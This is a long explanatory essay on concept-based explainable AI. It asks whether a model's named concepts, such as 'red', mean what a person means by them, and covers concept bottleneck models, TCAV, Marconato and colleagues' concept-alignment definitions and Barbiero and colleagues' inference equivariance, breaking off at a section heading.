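# When a model and a person use the same concept name, do they mean the same thing?

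## Explanations made of concepts, and the problem of a shared name

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Some methods explain an output by pointing to parts of the input. Others use concepts, which are properties such as "red", "striped" or "has a bone spur" that a model detects in an input and that a person is expected to recognise by name. These explanations inform a reader only if the model's "red" is close enough to the reader's "red". Researchers disagree about how to define that closeness, how to achieve it, and how much is needed.

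Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue for explanations made of concepts using the example of a photograph of a red sports car that a classifier has labelled "positive". The usual pixel-level explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels most responsible for the output, in this case the car. But those pixels also show something red and something sporty, so the map would look the same whether the classifier detects cars, redness or sportiness. These three classifiers would disagree about a red fire engine or a grey hatchback, and nobody could tell from the map which one they had.

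Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can read saliency maps correctly in a case where the right answer was known. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a printed caption that was sometimes correct and sometimes random. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to establish whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online looked at saliency maps and rated how much each had mattered. Their ratings were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Participants never saw a concept explanation, so the result is evidence against saliency maps but doesn't show that people read concept scores any better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding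 AI from the Inside*, still recommend saliency maps for debugging and first audits, but warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

### Where the concepts come from

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This definition covers most of the methods in use, but it doesn't include the concept's name. A person attaches a name, such as "red", to the function, and the methods differ in when and how that happens.

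In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concept names before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this older idea to modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first stage of the network, *g*, maps an image *x* to a short list of concept values. The second stage, *f*, computes the answer from that list alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Each training example is labelled with both its concepts and its answer. In the paper's medical example, each knee x-ray comes with ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a grade for the severity of arthritis. Each bird photograph comes with 112 yes-or-no attributes and a species. Training pushes each concept value towards the human label for that concept.

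Since the model computes its grade from the named variables, a radiologist who sees that it has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one value and see how the grade changes. In a simulation, correcting two of the ten findings lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But when Koh and colleagues trained a model with too little weight on the concept labels, putting in the true values made its grades slightly worse. Correcting "bone spur" helps only if the model uses the variable with that name to represent bone spurs.

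Human labels are expensive, and some later models don't use them. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a line of work that starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together. The network's text half turns the word "striped" into a vector, and an image scores high on "striped" if its vector points in a similar direction.

A concept-based explainer looks for concepts in a trained model that wasn't designed around them. It searches the model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce between input and output. The best-known explainer is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same work as the caption experiment. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output. The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs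 both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

For every zebra picture, TCAV then computes whether a tiny step in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra". The result is the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, yield some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard a concept if its results do not differ reliably from 0.5.

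This screens out noise, but a stable direction can still represent something other than what its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the photographs. The user named the direction "CEO" because that was the concept they had in mind when collecting the examples.

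Other explainers need no examples. They break the activations into a small number of recurring components, and people then name each component by looking at the pictures in which it is strongest. Explainers and bottleneck models have also begun to merge. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) first extracts concepts from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, and then trains a bottleneck on those concepts. Explainers carry an extra risk of being unfaithful, meaning that the concepts they extract may not reflect what the model computes.

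### A small explanation in numbers

However the concepts arise, the explanation is often a weighted sum. Marconato and colleagues write it as a list of pairs, one for each concept. Each pair has an activation, which is how strongly the concept is present, and a weight, which is how much the output depends on it. The concept's contribution is the product of the two. Suppose the sports car classifier has the concepts and invented numbers below, adds a constant of −2, and outputs "positive" when the total is above zero.

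| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| red | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| sporty | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The contributions add up to 4.25, and the constant brings the total to 2.25, so the answer is "positive", mostly because of "red". The reader can also predict the answer for a case they have not seen. If the same car were blue, "red" would be 0 and the total would be −0.75, so the answer should be "negative".

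Now suppose the variable labelled "red" actually responds to glossy paint. This car is both red and glossy, so every number in the table stays the same. But a glossy blue car will come out positive, and a reader who trusted the explanation will be wrong about it. The explanation has the right arithmetic and identifies the variable that mattered, but it gives that variable the wrong name.

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human labels doesn't rule this out. A variable trained on labels for "has stripes" may depend on background cues, and the user of an ordinary bottleneck model can't check this directly because they see only the variable's value. They consider such models interpretable only on the assumption "that the learned concepts mean what their names suggest".

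### Two observers of one image

Stating what would make the assumption true requires a description that includes the person. Kim and colleagues had already sketched one, in which an interpretation is a function from the machine's space of variables to people's space of concepts. Marconato and colleagues add the world, which contains generative factors, *G*, that cause an image, *X*. For the sports car, these factors might include the pigment in the paint, the curve of the body and the light. The machine maps the image to its internal variables, *M*, and a human observer maps the same image to their own concepts, *H*.

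Names belong to *H*. They are the person's words for the person's concepts. The explanation, however, uses a further set of variables, *Z*, which are part of *M* in a bottleneck model and which an explainer extracts from *M*. Writing "red" next to one of the variables in *Z* borrows a name from the human side, and the borrowing is legitimate if the two things that now share the name also share a meaning, or have meanings that are similar enough. This condition is concept alignment. (The word has nothing to do here with whether an AI system's goals agree with human values.)

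Whether a machine has the right concepts may depend on the person it is compared with, even if the machine has recovered the true factors behind its images. Marconato and colleagues give two examples. In one, a colour-blind observer may be unable to tell certain wavelengths of light apart, although those wavelengths help to cause the image. A machine variable that tracked the difference perfectly would be accurate, but that observer would have no concept to match it.

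Their other example is a ripe apple. It looks ripe because of biological processes in the tree's reproductive cycle, which most people know nothing about. "Redness" is not a cause of the apple's appearance, yet nearly everyone has the concept because it is useful to creatures like us. The example shows that the causes of a thing's appearance are not the same as the concepts people have for it, which is all the argument needs. The claim that redness is not a cause is more debatable, because the way the apple's skin reflects light does help to cause the photograph, and redness is close to that.

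Vocabularies also differ between people. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", a word that may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. So *H* stands for one particular person's concepts, and the labels in a training set may well come from someone else.

### Seeing, changing and measuring

The accounts of concept alignment use some tools from causal inference and information theory. A collection of 100 photographs, 50 of red sports cars and 50 of blue family cars, is enough to introduce them.

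Intervening on a variable means setting its value rather than observing it. Every red car in the collection of photographs is a sports car, so seeing that a car is red makes it certain that the car is a sports car. If someone repaints all 100 cars red, the chance that a red car is a sports car drops to one half, since paint doesn't change the shape of a family car. In the usual notation, *p*(sporty | colour = red) is 1 and *p*(sporty | *do*(colour ← red)) is 0.5.

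One can intervene on the world, by repainting the car, or on the model, by overwriting its value for "red". Koh and colleagues stress the difference. Swelling may be a good predictor of arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's value for swelling could then make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis.

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before looking at it. It is calculated in bits as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible value. If half the cars are red and half are blue, the entropy of colour is 1 bit, which is the uncertainty removed by answering one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all the cars are red, the entropy is 0.

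Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. In the collection, a car's shape determines its colour, so learning the shape reduces the uncertainty about colour from 1 bit to 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It would be about 0.53 bits if five of the sports cars were blue and five of the family cars were red, and 0 if shape and colour were unrelated.

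A machine variable that responds only to sporty shapes carries the full bit of information about colour in the original collection, and it matches human labels for "red" on every photograph. If we repaint half the cars of each shape red and the other half blue, the variable carries no information about colour. A perfect match with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a variable's name is correct when properties in the data occur together. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that measures of information describe how a representation encodes something and do not directly establish causal mechanisms. Problems can also arise when colour and shape coincide only partly. A variable may track its own concept fairly well and also carry information about something else, which researchers call concept leakage.

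### What is in dispute

Marconato and colleagues' condition uses the phrase "similar enough" without specifying what has to be similar. Their own proposal depends on whether a person could work out which name belongs to which of the machine's variables by changing things in the world and watching those variables. Others look for agreement between what the person and the machine would predict, or for structure in the world that would lead both to the same concepts. Another view is that people should be the ones to learn the machine's concepts.

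Whether anyone can meet such a standard depends on how human labels shape the meaning of a variable that can also encode whatever happens to correlate with them, whether the right meaning can arise without labels, and whose concepts the machine is supposed to match.

It is also unclear how closely a model's concepts must match a reader's for the reader to understand an explanation. Marconato and colleagues concede that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so an explanation may not need perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement may not be enough, because a model can have all the right concepts and still combine them in ways too complex for a person to follow, as *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) points out.

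## Shared meaning as successful transfer of names

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* proposes that a person and a machine share concepts if name transfer between them would succeed. Name transfer means attaching the person's concept names to the machine's variables. Suppose a model has learned its concepts without human labels. To name them, someone runs human-annotated pictures through the model and looks for variables whose values match the annotations. Marconato and colleagues compare this to giving a person a set of knobs, one for each of the person's concepts, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the knob for "red", and if only one variable moves, the person names it "red" and goes on to the next knob.

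Marconato and colleagues don't expect anyone to carry out the whole procedure, which they called "purely hypothetical" in a published reply to a referee. They want a mathematical property that researchers can measure and that guarantees the procedure would work, and they define concept alignment as that property.

### Two conditions on a machine variable

The definition describes how the machine's variables depend on whatever the knobs control. It starts with features of the world that a person can understand, such as the colour and shape of an object. Fixing these features still leaves many possible pictures, because the lighting or the background can vary, and the machine's variables take some value for each picture. Averaging over the pictures gives the probability of each machine value for a given setting of the features:

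*p*(*M* | *G*) = the average of *p*(*M* | *x*) over pictures *x* from *p*(*X* | *G*)

Marconato and colleagues treat this as a map from *G* to *M*, and add that the same definition works with the person's own concepts, *H*, in place of *G*. Each machine variable that should have a name must then have the form

*M*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*H*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ), where *i* = *π*(*j*).

Here *π* is a list that pairs each machine variable *j* with one human concept *i*. The function *μ*ⱼ turns the value of that concept into the value of the machine variable. *N*ⱼ is independent noise, included because a learned detector is never exact. Every concept on the list needs at least one machine variable. A concept can have several, since a person can trace them all back to it.

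The first condition is that no machine variable mixes concepts. As long as *H*ᵢ keeps its value, *M*ⱼ must not change, even if someone forces the other concepts to new values. The second condition is that *μ*ⱼ is monotonic on average, so as the concept increases, the average value of the machine variable either always rises or always falls.

In an invented example of what these conditions allow, redness and gloss each range from 0 to 1, and there are three machine variables without noise. The person starts with a car whose redness is 0.2 and gloss is 0.3. They raise the redness to 0.8, return it to 0.2, and then raise the gloss to 0.9.

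| Machine variable | Start | Redness raised to 0.8 | Gloss raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × redness + 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| redness + gloss | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| \|redness − 0.5\| | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rescaled variable, 10 × redness + 2, meets both conditions. It doesn't depend on gloss and rises whenever redness rises, so the person can call it "red" and learn to read its scale. The sum mixes two concepts, so the person has no single name for it. A reading of 1.1 could come from a very red car with little gloss or a very glossy car with little red.

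The folded variable, |redness − 0.5|, doesn't mix redness with gloss, because gloss never affects it. But it falls as redness goes from 0 to 0.5 and rises from 0.5 to 1, so it isn't monotonic. The person in the table turned the "red" knob a long way, saw the same reading before and after, and might reasonably conclude that the variable has nothing to do with red.

Marconato and colleagues describe monotonicity as a conservative guarantee that a person could do the naming, and say that particular applications may need something stricter. For example, the twentieth power of redness is monotonic, but it gives 0.12 for a car whose redness is 0.9, and a reader who sees "red: 0.12" will picture a car that is hardly red. A variable equal to −10 × redness is also monotonic, but a person who only reads the explanation won't know that −8 means bright red, as someone who has turned the knobs would.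 So alignment ensures that a simple translation exists, but somebody still has to give it to the reader.

The definition also sets no limit on the noise. A variable equal to 0.01 × redness plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 meets both conditions. A person would need about 80,000 readings at each end of the scale to distinguish no red from full red with reasonable confidence.

### Why disentanglement is only half of it

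Machine learning researchers have long hoped that disentangled representations would be interpretable. A representation is disentangled if each machine variable carries information about at most one factor. Marconato and colleagues use a version of this definition based on forced changes to the factors. A factor completely shields a machine variable if, while that factor is held fixed, no forced change to the other factors affects the variable. The representation is disentangled if every machine variable has a factor that completely shields it.

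The sum of redness and gloss fails this test. Suppose redness and gloss are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If someone sets redness to 1 and leaves gloss alone, the sum averages 1.5. If they also set gloss to 1, the sum is 2. Fixing redness therefore doesn't shield the sum from changes in gloss, nor does fixing gloss shield it from changes in redness. The folded variable passes, because once redness is 0.2, its value is 0.3 whatever happens to gloss.

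Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the no-mixing condition. If a variable depends on only one factor, changing the others has no effect on it while that factor is fixed, so it passes the test. If it depends on two factors, changing one can still affect it while the other is fixed, so it fails. Neither direction of the proof requires monotonicity. A disentangled representation can therefore contain folded variables, or even variables that shuffle the scale, for example by mapping redness values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

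The shuffled variable is the more instructive example because it loses no information. A computer with a lookup table could recover the exact redness of every car. A person adjusting the variables would quickly find the one for redness, since it changes nothing else, but couldn't predict how red the car would be at the next setting. Disentanglement therefore helps people find the variable to name, but not read its values. It also ensures that the variable cannot leak information about other concepts, because it depends on only one.

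### Concepts that come in groups

Some representations mix concepts harmlessly. Suppose a person thinks of an object's position as its distance to the right of a corner and its distance above it, while the machine stores the straight-line distance from the corner and an angle. For an object 3 units to the right and 4 units up, the machine stores a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. If the person slides the object left until it is directly above the corner, the machine stores a distance of 4 and an angle of 90 degrees. Changing one human concept has changed both machine variables, and each of those variables depends on both human concepts, so the no-mixing condition fails even though the machine clearly represents position.

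Marconato and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing blocks of variables. Variables can mix within a block, but each block of machine variables must depend on only one block of human concepts. The person then transfers names block by block. This also covers categories such as vehicle type, which a machine might represent with three variables, for "car", "van" and "bus", with exactly one switched on at a time. Hue is also a natural candidate for a block, since it runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, and no single monotonic scale can represent a circle without a jump.

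Monotonicity makes little sense for a map between whole blocks, so two other requirements replace it. The map must be invertible on average, meaning that the machine's values determine the person's. It must also be simulatable, meaning that the person can predict its results. A map that rotates, shifts and rescales coordinates is simulatable. Marconato and colleagues contrast this with conformal maps, which preserve the angles between lines but can bend straight lines into curves. Such a map may be invertible and still very hard to follow. They also think that the concepts in a block should belong together. If "nose shape" and "sky colour" shared a block, changing a nose could alter the machine's representation of the sky, and the person would struggle to work out how the two had been combined.

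The blocks have to be small for this definition to exclude much. If all of a person's concepts were in one block, all mixing would happen within it, and the no-mixing condition would exclude nothing. The only requirement left would be that a person can follow the map, which is the part of the definition with no mathematical content.

### Concepts that cause one another

The simple definition assumes that changing one concept doesn't change the others, just as repainting a car doesn't change its shape. But heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and people who know this treat the effect as part of what temperature is. According to Marconato and colleagues, they would not give the name "temperature" to a variable in the model unless changing it had a similar effect on the model's representation of colour.

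In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a machine has one variable for temperature in Celsius, another for temperature in Fahrenheit and a third for colour. Suppose a person heats a grey bar from 20 to 800 degrees Celsius and it glows red. All three variables change, so the person can't yet tell which ones track temperature and which track colour. If they paint a cold bar red, only the colour variable changes. If they heat a bar while somehow holding its colour fixed, only the two temperature variables change. Marconato and colleagues prove that block-wise alignment guarantees this pattern. When the person forces one block of concepts to a value, forced changes to the other blocks don't affect the matching machine variables. They conclude that name transfer can succeed even when concepts cause one another, as long as the person doesn't change too many things at once.

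All of this can happen even if the machine contains no connection between temperature and colour, because the connection is in the metal. Heating the bar changes the picture, which changes the machine's variables. The missing connection matters when someone alters the machine's variables directly, without a new picture.

To cover that case, Marconato and colleagues use causal abstraction, a theory of when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. They suppose the person has a causal model of their concepts and the machine has a causal model of its variables. This gives two ways to work out how heating the bar affects the machine's variables.

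We can work out the effect of an intervention on the machine's variables in two ways. The first is to apply the intervention in the person's model and then translate the result. Setting the temperature to 800 degrees makes the colour red, which translates into machine variables as 800 and red. The second is to translate the intervention first, set the machine's temperature variable to 800, and use the machine's own causal model to work out the consequences. If both routes give the same result for every possible intervention, mathematicians say that the diagram of the routes commutes. Marconato and colleagues call the machine's model an aligned causal abstraction of the person's if the diagram commutes and the translation is a block-wise alignment.

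The two routes can disagree even when every variable matches the right concept. Suppose the machine's temperature and colour variables exactly match the person's concepts, but the machine's causal model has no link from temperature to colour. The first route gives 800 and red, as before. The second gives 800 and grey, because changing temperature in the machine's model doesn't change colour. Marconato and colleagues conclude that aligned variables are necessary for name transfer but may not be sufficient if the two causal models are very different. This seems to conflict with their earlier conclusion that block-wise alignment is sufficient in the general case. The two conclusions are compatible if the earlier one applies when a person changes the world and the later one applies when a person changes the machine.

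Ordinary concept bottleneck models have no such link either, so overwriting "temperature" leaves "colour" unchanged. A user who raises the temperature to get the model's prediction for a hot bar will get its prediction for a bar that is hot but still grey. Even when the names are right, the experiment can mislead a user who expects the model's concepts to affect one another as their own do.

### How many examples it takes to find the names

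Marconato and colleagues also argue that alignment makes naming easier. Suppose an invertible map connects *n* concepts, each either present or absent, with the machine's variables. Finding an arbitrary map may take up to 2ⁿ labelled examples, but if the variables are aligned with the concepts, about *n* interventions are enough, because changing a concept once shows which variable corresponds to it.

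For ten concepts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of present and absent. An arbitrary invertible map pairs each combination with a different pattern of the machine's variables. Knowing the pattern for a car that is red and sporty only rules out that pattern for a car that is red, sporty and glossy, so the person has to see practically all 1,024 combinations to learn the map. If the variables are aligned, the person needs only ten changes to a single picture, one for each concept, noting which variable flips each time.

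The contrast arises mostly because the map is allowed to be arbitrary. Suppose the machine had ten numerical variables, each a different weighted sum of the ten concepts. Every variable would violate the no-mixing condition, but if the sums were invertible, each concept would be a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and 11 well-chosen examples without noise would be enough to find the weights and the constant. TCAV's linear classifiers rely on simple relationships of this kind. So when alignment fails, naming takes many examples only if the map is also irregular.

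The saving doesn't depend on interventions either. If ten variables are aligned and free of noise, and each concept appears in a random half of the pictures independently of the others, then 12 labelled pictures are enough to match every variable to its concept at least 97 per cent of the time.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved a result of this type for noisy numerical variables. For each human concept, their method predicts the labels from all the machine variables at once, with a penalty that pushes the influence of most variables to zero. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the strongest remaining influences. The number of labels that guarantees a correct pairing with high probability grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts.

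They tested the method on computer-generated images of objects that varied in position, rotation, colour and lighting. A trained network had already separated these features, and the task was to match its variables to the features. With 10 labelled images, the simplest version of the method matched 49 per cent of the features to the wrong variable. The error rate fell to 3 per cent with 100 images and to zero with 1,000.

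The values were harder to recover than the names. Even with 10,000 labelled images and every name matched to the correct variable, the simplest version explained only 44 per cent of the variation in the features' true values, and a more flexible one 55 per cent. As with the shuffled scale, someone can know which variable to call "rotation" without being able to say how far the object has turned.

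To obtain their guarantee, Fokkema and colleagues assume that a person's concepts correspond one to one with the causal variables behind the images, apart from their order and scale. That assumption rules out the colour-blind observer. It also avoids a difficulty with the account of name transfer that appears when the knobs control a person's concepts rather than features of the world.

### What turning the knob for "red" could mean

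The account's own diagram shows the difficulty, although Marconato and colleagues don't draw the inference. In the diagram, the image causes both the machine's variables and the person's concepts, and no arrow leads from the person's concepts to the image or the machine. An intervention changes only what lies further along the arrows. If a hypnotist made someone see a blue car in a photograph as red, the photograph and all the machine's variables would stay the same.

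If "forcing a human concept to a value" means this, the definition gives absurd results. Forcing the person's concepts never changes any machine variable, so every machine variable satisfies the no-mixing condition. But none satisfies the monotonicity condition, so no machine could be aligned with anyone.

The definition works for features of the world because they cause the image. For example, changing the pigment in a car's paint changes the photograph, which changes the machine's variables. But as the colour-blind observer and the ripe apple showed, the concepts people name can differ from the causes of what they see, and the knobs control only the causes.

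Marconato and colleagues describe the map from *H* to *M* as an average over images and the factors behind them, so we could leave out the forcing and just observe which machine values go with which human concepts. But observation can't separate concepts that always occur together. In the collection of red sports cars and blue family cars, a variable that responds only to sporty shapes is as monotonic in "red" as it is in "sporty", so it could have either name.

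Fokkema and colleagues face the same limit. If two machine variables are completely correlated, their method cannot determine which one belongs to a concept, no matter how many labels it has. Their guarantee covers only correlations below 1/14 (about 0.07), although the method also worked in simulations with much higher correlations. They give the example of a model that learns "cow" from pictures taken in Switzerland and associates the concept with mountains.

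So the person has to change either the image or something that produces it, then observe how both their own concepts and the machine's variables change. Marconato and colleagues suggest this in their reply to the referee, where the person turns the "hue" knob by changing the hue of a shape in the input picture. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) argues for changing the hidden factor behind the image rather than the pixels. A change of background, for example, is hard to describe in pixels because the background occupies different pixels in every image.

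Either way, the person can no longer turn the knob for "red" alone. They can only make cars or pictures look redder, which may change other things too. Suppose a machine variable measures gloss, and the person repaints a dull blue car in shiny red. Its redness goes from 0 to 1 and its gloss from 0.2 to 0.9. The variable rises from 0.2 to 0.9, nothing else on the display moves, and the person calls the variable "red". They would have discovered the mistake if they had used matt red paint, which would have left both the gloss and the variable at 0.2.

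But to choose the matt paint, they have to know that gloss matters, and they may have no concept for the factor misleading them. An observer who can't tell two wavelengths apart can't hold one fixed while changing the other. Name transfer may then go wrong without the observer being able to notice.

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) identify a deeper problem with deciding whether someone has changed only what they meant to change. They distinguish actions, which people take in the world, from interventions, which are operations in a mathematical model. No one can test a model's predictions about interventions until they have specified which actions count as which interventions.

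Jørgensen and colleagues present a dialogue in which Sofia is certain that one quantity, A, causes another, B. She predicts that fixing B at 5 will leave A with its usual spread of values, and she asks Omar to try it. Omar finds a way to fix B at 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. He eventually does something that gives the result she predicted, and she takes this as proof that she was right. But her prediction could not have failed, because she accepted an action as the right intervention only if its outcome matched that prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations also counts as correct about interventions. They also show that the rule is hard to avoid, because several requirements that each look reasonable together lead to it.

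Name transfer is open to the same circularity. Someone convinced that the seventh variable means "red" might repaint a car and see the twelfth variable change instead. They can always keep the name by saying that the new paint must have changed something else. To rule this out, they have to decide beforehand which actions count as changing redness alone, such as repainting with a paint that a gloss meter shows has the same finish. Jørgensen and colleagues think that experimental protocols and background knowledge often settle this implicitly for scientists.

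The definition can be revised so that it doesn't require intervening inside a person's head. The revised definition covers all the pictures that could arise, including any that people could make by repainting cars or editing photographs. The machine's "red" is aligned if it takes the same value, apart from independent noise, for any two pictures that the person finds equally red, and if its average value either always rises or always falls as pictures look redder to the person. Both conditions remain, but they now compare how two observers, the person and the machine, respond to the same pictures. Repainting and editing still matter because they supply matt red cars and red family cars, which an ordinary collection may lack.

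Testing the repaired definition requires knowing how red each picture looks to the person. One of the paper's referees objected that human concepts are usually inaccessible, so nobody could verify alignment in general. Marconato and colleagues replied that they mean concepts people can put into words, so people can be asked to annotate pictures with them. They accept that annotation is expensive but think it can't be avoided.

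### What a person can follow

The requirement that a map be simulatable remains undefined. Marconato and colleagues write that it depends on a person's cognitive limits and knowledge, and that no definition is likely to satisfy everyone. Their preprint called the question of which concepts belong together in a block "fundamentally a psychological issue" and proposed user studies to find out which maps people can simulate. When a referee asked for a reference for the claim about psychology, they removed the claim, saying it wasn't central to their message.

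Block-wise alignment seems to depend centrally on what a person can follow. For a single concept, monotonicity is an imperfect mathematical stand-in for this, but blocks have no stand-in, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is aligned. For example, a map that is obvious to an engineer who uses polar coordinates every day might defeat another reader, and the model would then be aligned only with the engineer. This fits the view that interpretability depends on the observer, but it means that mathematics alone can't determine whether a model is aligned.

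Some experiments come close to the user studies that the preprint proposed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) works with generative models, which turn a short list of internal variables into a picture or other output. Participants try to reproduce a target by adjusting the variables and seeing how the output changes. Their success measures how well they understand the variables. A review, *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024), reports that the task distinguished entangled from disentangled models on synthetic data, and that its designers recommend combining it with other methods, especially on real data.

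This is name transfer in reverse, because people adjust the model's variables and watch how a picture changes. It shows that researchers can measure how well people anticipate the effects of a variable, and that mixing matters to real users as well as to the theory. But it requires a model that can produce pictures from its variables, which most classifiers can't do. A participant may also reach the target by trial and error without having a name for any of the variables.

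## Shared meaning as agreement in prediction

A person can use a machine successfully without knowing what its parts represent, as long as their own reasoning leads to the same results as the machine's. Pietro Barbiero and several co-authors base an account of interpretability on this idea. Their account starts from whether the person can predict what the machine will do, whereas name transfer needs machine variables that don't mix concepts and that rise or fall steadily with them.

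Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* with an example in which Donald Duck is too cold to sleep and has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display. The wheel is set to 1, and the display shows 3. Donald turns the wheel to 6. Later he is sweating, and the display shows 1. He turns the wheel to 4, sees the display change to 2, and expects to be comfortable again.

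Donald can now work out in two ways what happens at position 6. He can follow the machine, where position 6 leads to a display of 1, which means he is uncomfortable. Or he can translate position 6 into his own terms as high heat, which makes him uncomfortable. Both routes give the same answer, and neither requires him to translate his own terms back into the machine's. He couldn't do that anyway, because he was uncomfortable both when the display showed 1 and when it showed 3. He has seen only three of the eight positions, so he may be wrong about the rest.

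### Two routes around a square

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a definition, which they call inference equivariance. It can be drawn as a square. The model's input is at the top left and its output at the top right. Below them are the same input and output in the person's own terms. Running the model leads along the top, the person's reasoning leads along the bottom, and a translation leads down each side. If *m* is the model, *h* the person's reasoning and *τ* the translation, the model is interpretable to that person when

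*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

Their example is a model that takes two numbers describing a picture of a digit and returns a third. Someone proposes to translate the first number as "one", the second as "red" and the output as "even".

| Picture | First input ("one") | Second input ("red") | Output ("even") |
|---|---|---|---|
| red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| black 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| black 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

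For the black 0, the model returns 1, which translates as "even". The person can instead translate the inputs first, which gives "not a one, not red". If the only digits are 0 and 1, the picture must show a 0, which the person knows is even. The two methods agree here and for the other two pictures.

However, the table has no red 1, so a model that called a red 1 "even" would still agree with the person on all three rows while disagreeing about that input. The definition covers every input, so three matching rows show only partial interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

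The definition also depends on what counts as a translation. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, because the definition only requires that some translation and some way of reasoning make the two routes agree. But the translation could simply state the model's answer. If it turns each picture into the sentence "the model will answer 'even'" or "the model will answer 'odd'", the person only has to repeat the answer, and the two routes always agree.

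Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result about causal abstraction, which also compares two routes. Under fairly weak assumptions, if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they tested untrained language models with random weights against an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. Untrained models cannot do this task, but the researchers found translations that gave them a perfect score. So agreement between the two routes is informative only if the translation is limited.

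### Why a few concepts make checking possible

Even with a fixed translation, there are too many inputs to check. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion pictures a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. Checking only the training pictures wouldn't guarantee anything about the others.

Barbiero and colleagues therefore replace the pixels with a small set of concepts, *C*. They assume that the concepts keep practically all the information that the input, *X*, carries about the answer, *Y*, so that *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X*), where *I* is mutual information. They call such a set lossless. They also assume that once the concepts are known, the pixels add no information about the answer. All pictures with the same concept values then get the same answer, so one check covers them all. Ten yes-or-no concepts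 have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

They summarise this in a theorem on bounded verification. For inputs with *D* features, someone can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(*D*) steps if and only if three conditions hold:

- There is a lossless set of *K* concepts, with *K* smaller than *D*.
- Given these concepts, the other features carry no further information about the answer.
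- The translation is sound, in a sense explained below, for every concept and for the answer.

The proof that these conditions are enough works by counting. With yes-or-no concepts, there are at most 2ᴷ combinations to check, and 2ᴷ < exp(*K*) < exp(*D*). The "only if" half is less convincing. With black-and-white pixels, checking every picture takes 2ᴰ steps, which is already fewer than exp(*D*), so one can meet the theorem's bound without concepts. The conditions also allow a set whose only concept is the answer itself, such as using "even" to predict "even", which keeps all the information but explains nothing.

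A bigger limitation is that the 1,024 checks cover only the step from concepts to answer. The step from pixels to concepts still has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. The theorem assumes a sound translation for this step, which amounts to assuming that the machine's "red" and the person's "red" apply to the same pictures. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* acknowledges that the generation of concepts "requires a separate verification procedure". So the theorem makes it feasible to check whether a person and a model reason alike, provided they already share their concepts.

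### What makes a translation sound

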